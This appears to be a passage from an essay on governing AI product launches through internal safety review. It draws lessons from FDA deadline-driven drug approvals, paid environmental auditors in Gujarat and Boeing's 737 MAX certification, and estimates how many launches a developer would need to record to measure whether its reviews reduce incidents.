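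*Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study by Nicholas Downing and others, who had no part in the original argument. The study again found a link between approval near the deadline and later safety events, in a sample that also included biologics, which are medicines made from living organisms. Drugs with the shortest reviews had fewer safety events, which suggests that a quick review is not in itself the problem. Reviewers may finish early because a drug is straightforward, and run up against the deadline because they still have doubts.

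Difficult drugs may reach the deadline more often and cause more trouble whatever the reviewers do, which is the main reason for caution about the whole literature. Evidence about informal deadlines helps a little with this problem. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approved 18.64% of their drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months, although no rule required this. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays, with a rise before the Lunar New Year only in Asian countries.

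Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including deaths, even when Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the year and other differences. The December drugs did not appear to be more novel in chemistry or function, and companies did not seem to be timing their applications to get an easier review. Officials approved especially many drugs in December when they had approved few earlier in the year, and the drugs from those Decembers had even more reported side effects. The researchers think officials were hurrying to finish pending applications. They say they could not measure the benefits of getting drugs to patients sooner, so they cannot tell whether the public was worse off overall.

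This finding seems the most likely of those from regulators to apply to AI developers. The FDA's reviewers bunched their decisions before a deadline even though they had no product to sell. People who work for the company that wants to launch probably feel more pressure, especially if the deadline is a competitor's event. The size of the effect may be quite different, because drug reviewers spend months on a fixed application, while an AI model can change during a week-long review.

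Carpenter and colleagues also suggest that the damage happens in the last stage of review. Using records from the FDA's advisory committees, they argue that the deadline left officials less time to settle the warnings on the label and the plans for managing risk. A drug that deserves approval may therefore go out with poor instructions. For an AI launch, the equivalent would be a rushed decision about who gets access, what the product can do without approval, and what staff will monitor. A developer could schedule these decisions well before the launch date.

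Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which regulators re-review some drugs approved during busy periods before giving final approval. This would suit a developer that approves many launches in the week before its annual conference. Moving some of the launches to other dates would be better, because a second review by the same tired staff may not find much.

### Reviewers paid by the company they review

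Plants in Gujarat also had to commission environmental audits, and they normally chose and paid the auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019), a report from 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, describes a two-year experiment with a different arrangement. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, while independent agencies checked the auditors' work. These auditors' reports became more accurate, and the plants polluted less.

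The reform combined several changes, so we can't tell how much the payment mattered compared with the random assignment or the checks. A developer could copy all three by paying its reviewers from a central budget, rotating them among product teams, and having someone else repeat a sample of their work. However, reviewers would lose some of their local knowledge when they changed teams. Outside assessors have a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that chooses them and decides whether to invite them back, even if it doesn't pay them.

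Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when reviewers depend on the company they review and the stakes are much higher. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long relied on manufacturers' employees for part of the work because they know the designs better than its own staff do. From 2009, Boeing chose, paid and managed a unit of its employees who checked compliance on the FAA's behalf.

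Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated for 18 months and published its final report in September 2020.

The committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. One of these employees also knew in 2017 that a light meant to warn pilots when sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the new aircraft, and accepted a plan to wait three years to fix it.

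How Boeing labeled MCAS also mattered. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they described it as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful, and the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change. A product team could mislead a central review team in the same way by describing a new capability as a minor update or by adding one after the questionnaire.

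The committee also had evidence of pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. These results depend on who chose to answer, but in 2019 a separate panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities also found signs of undue pressure.

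Being outside Boeing didn't fully protect the FAA's judgement either. The committee described cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

Official reviewers disagreed about what this meant for delegation in general. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating. The committee had a point. Investigators looked closely at the MAX only after it had crashed, and manufacturers' employees had helped certify many aircraft that flew safely for decades, so the case shows that delegation can fail badly but not how often it does.

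Congress kept delegation but tightened it in a law passed in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and forbids companies to interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain decisions about new or critical features.

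An expert panel required by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made interference and retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay decisions and furlough rankings. This fits the earlier argument that the central safety office should evaluate embedded reviewers.

The FAA has also returned some authority gradually. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of this work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. An AI developer could use a similar arrangement to test whether a product team is ready to approve its own low-risk launches, as long as the same auditors check both the team's decisions and the safety reviewers' decisions.

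Like Boeing's employees, every reviewer at an AI developer is paid by the company that wants to launch. Her position may be weaker than theirs. Boeing's employees applied detailed public standards for an agency that could ground the aircraft, whereas an AI reviewer often applies her company's own rules and reports to executives who can change them.

### What a developer would have to record

All of these researchers needed outcomes to compare. In Downing's study, half of the drugs that had a safety event went more than 4.2 years before the first one. A developer that replaces its models every few months can't wait that long to learn whether its reviewers are too lenient.

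A developer also needs enough launches to learn, for example, whether approvals in the last two days before a launch date lead to more incidents. If 15% of those launches cause an incident, compared with 5% of the rest, it needs about 140 launches in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the rates are 1.5% and 0.5%, it needs about 1,550 in each. Meta reviews enough ordinary products to do this, but a company with a handful of major model releases a year could not do it for frontier models.

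Such a developer could instead count smaller, more frequent problems, such as justified monitoring alerts or flaws that an auditor found after approval. This works only if staff define the problems the same way for every launch and someone outside the product team counts them. Otherwise, a team that monitors its product carefully will appear to have a worse record than one that barely monitors. Even good counts of small failures may be a poor guide to catastrophic ones, which can have different causes.

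Comparisons also need launches that are alike except for the review. OSHA used a lottery to choose which of its listed workplaces to inspect, so the inspected and uninspected ones were comparable. A review team that has 60 similar medium-risk launches and time for 20 could choose the 20 at random, then compare incidents in the reviewed and unreviewed launches. It would give up little, since it had no good reason to prefer one of those launches to another, and after a few years it would know how much harm its reviews prevent. It should not do this with models that might cross a capability threshold, because leaving even one unreviewed could cause far too much harm to justify what the team would learn.
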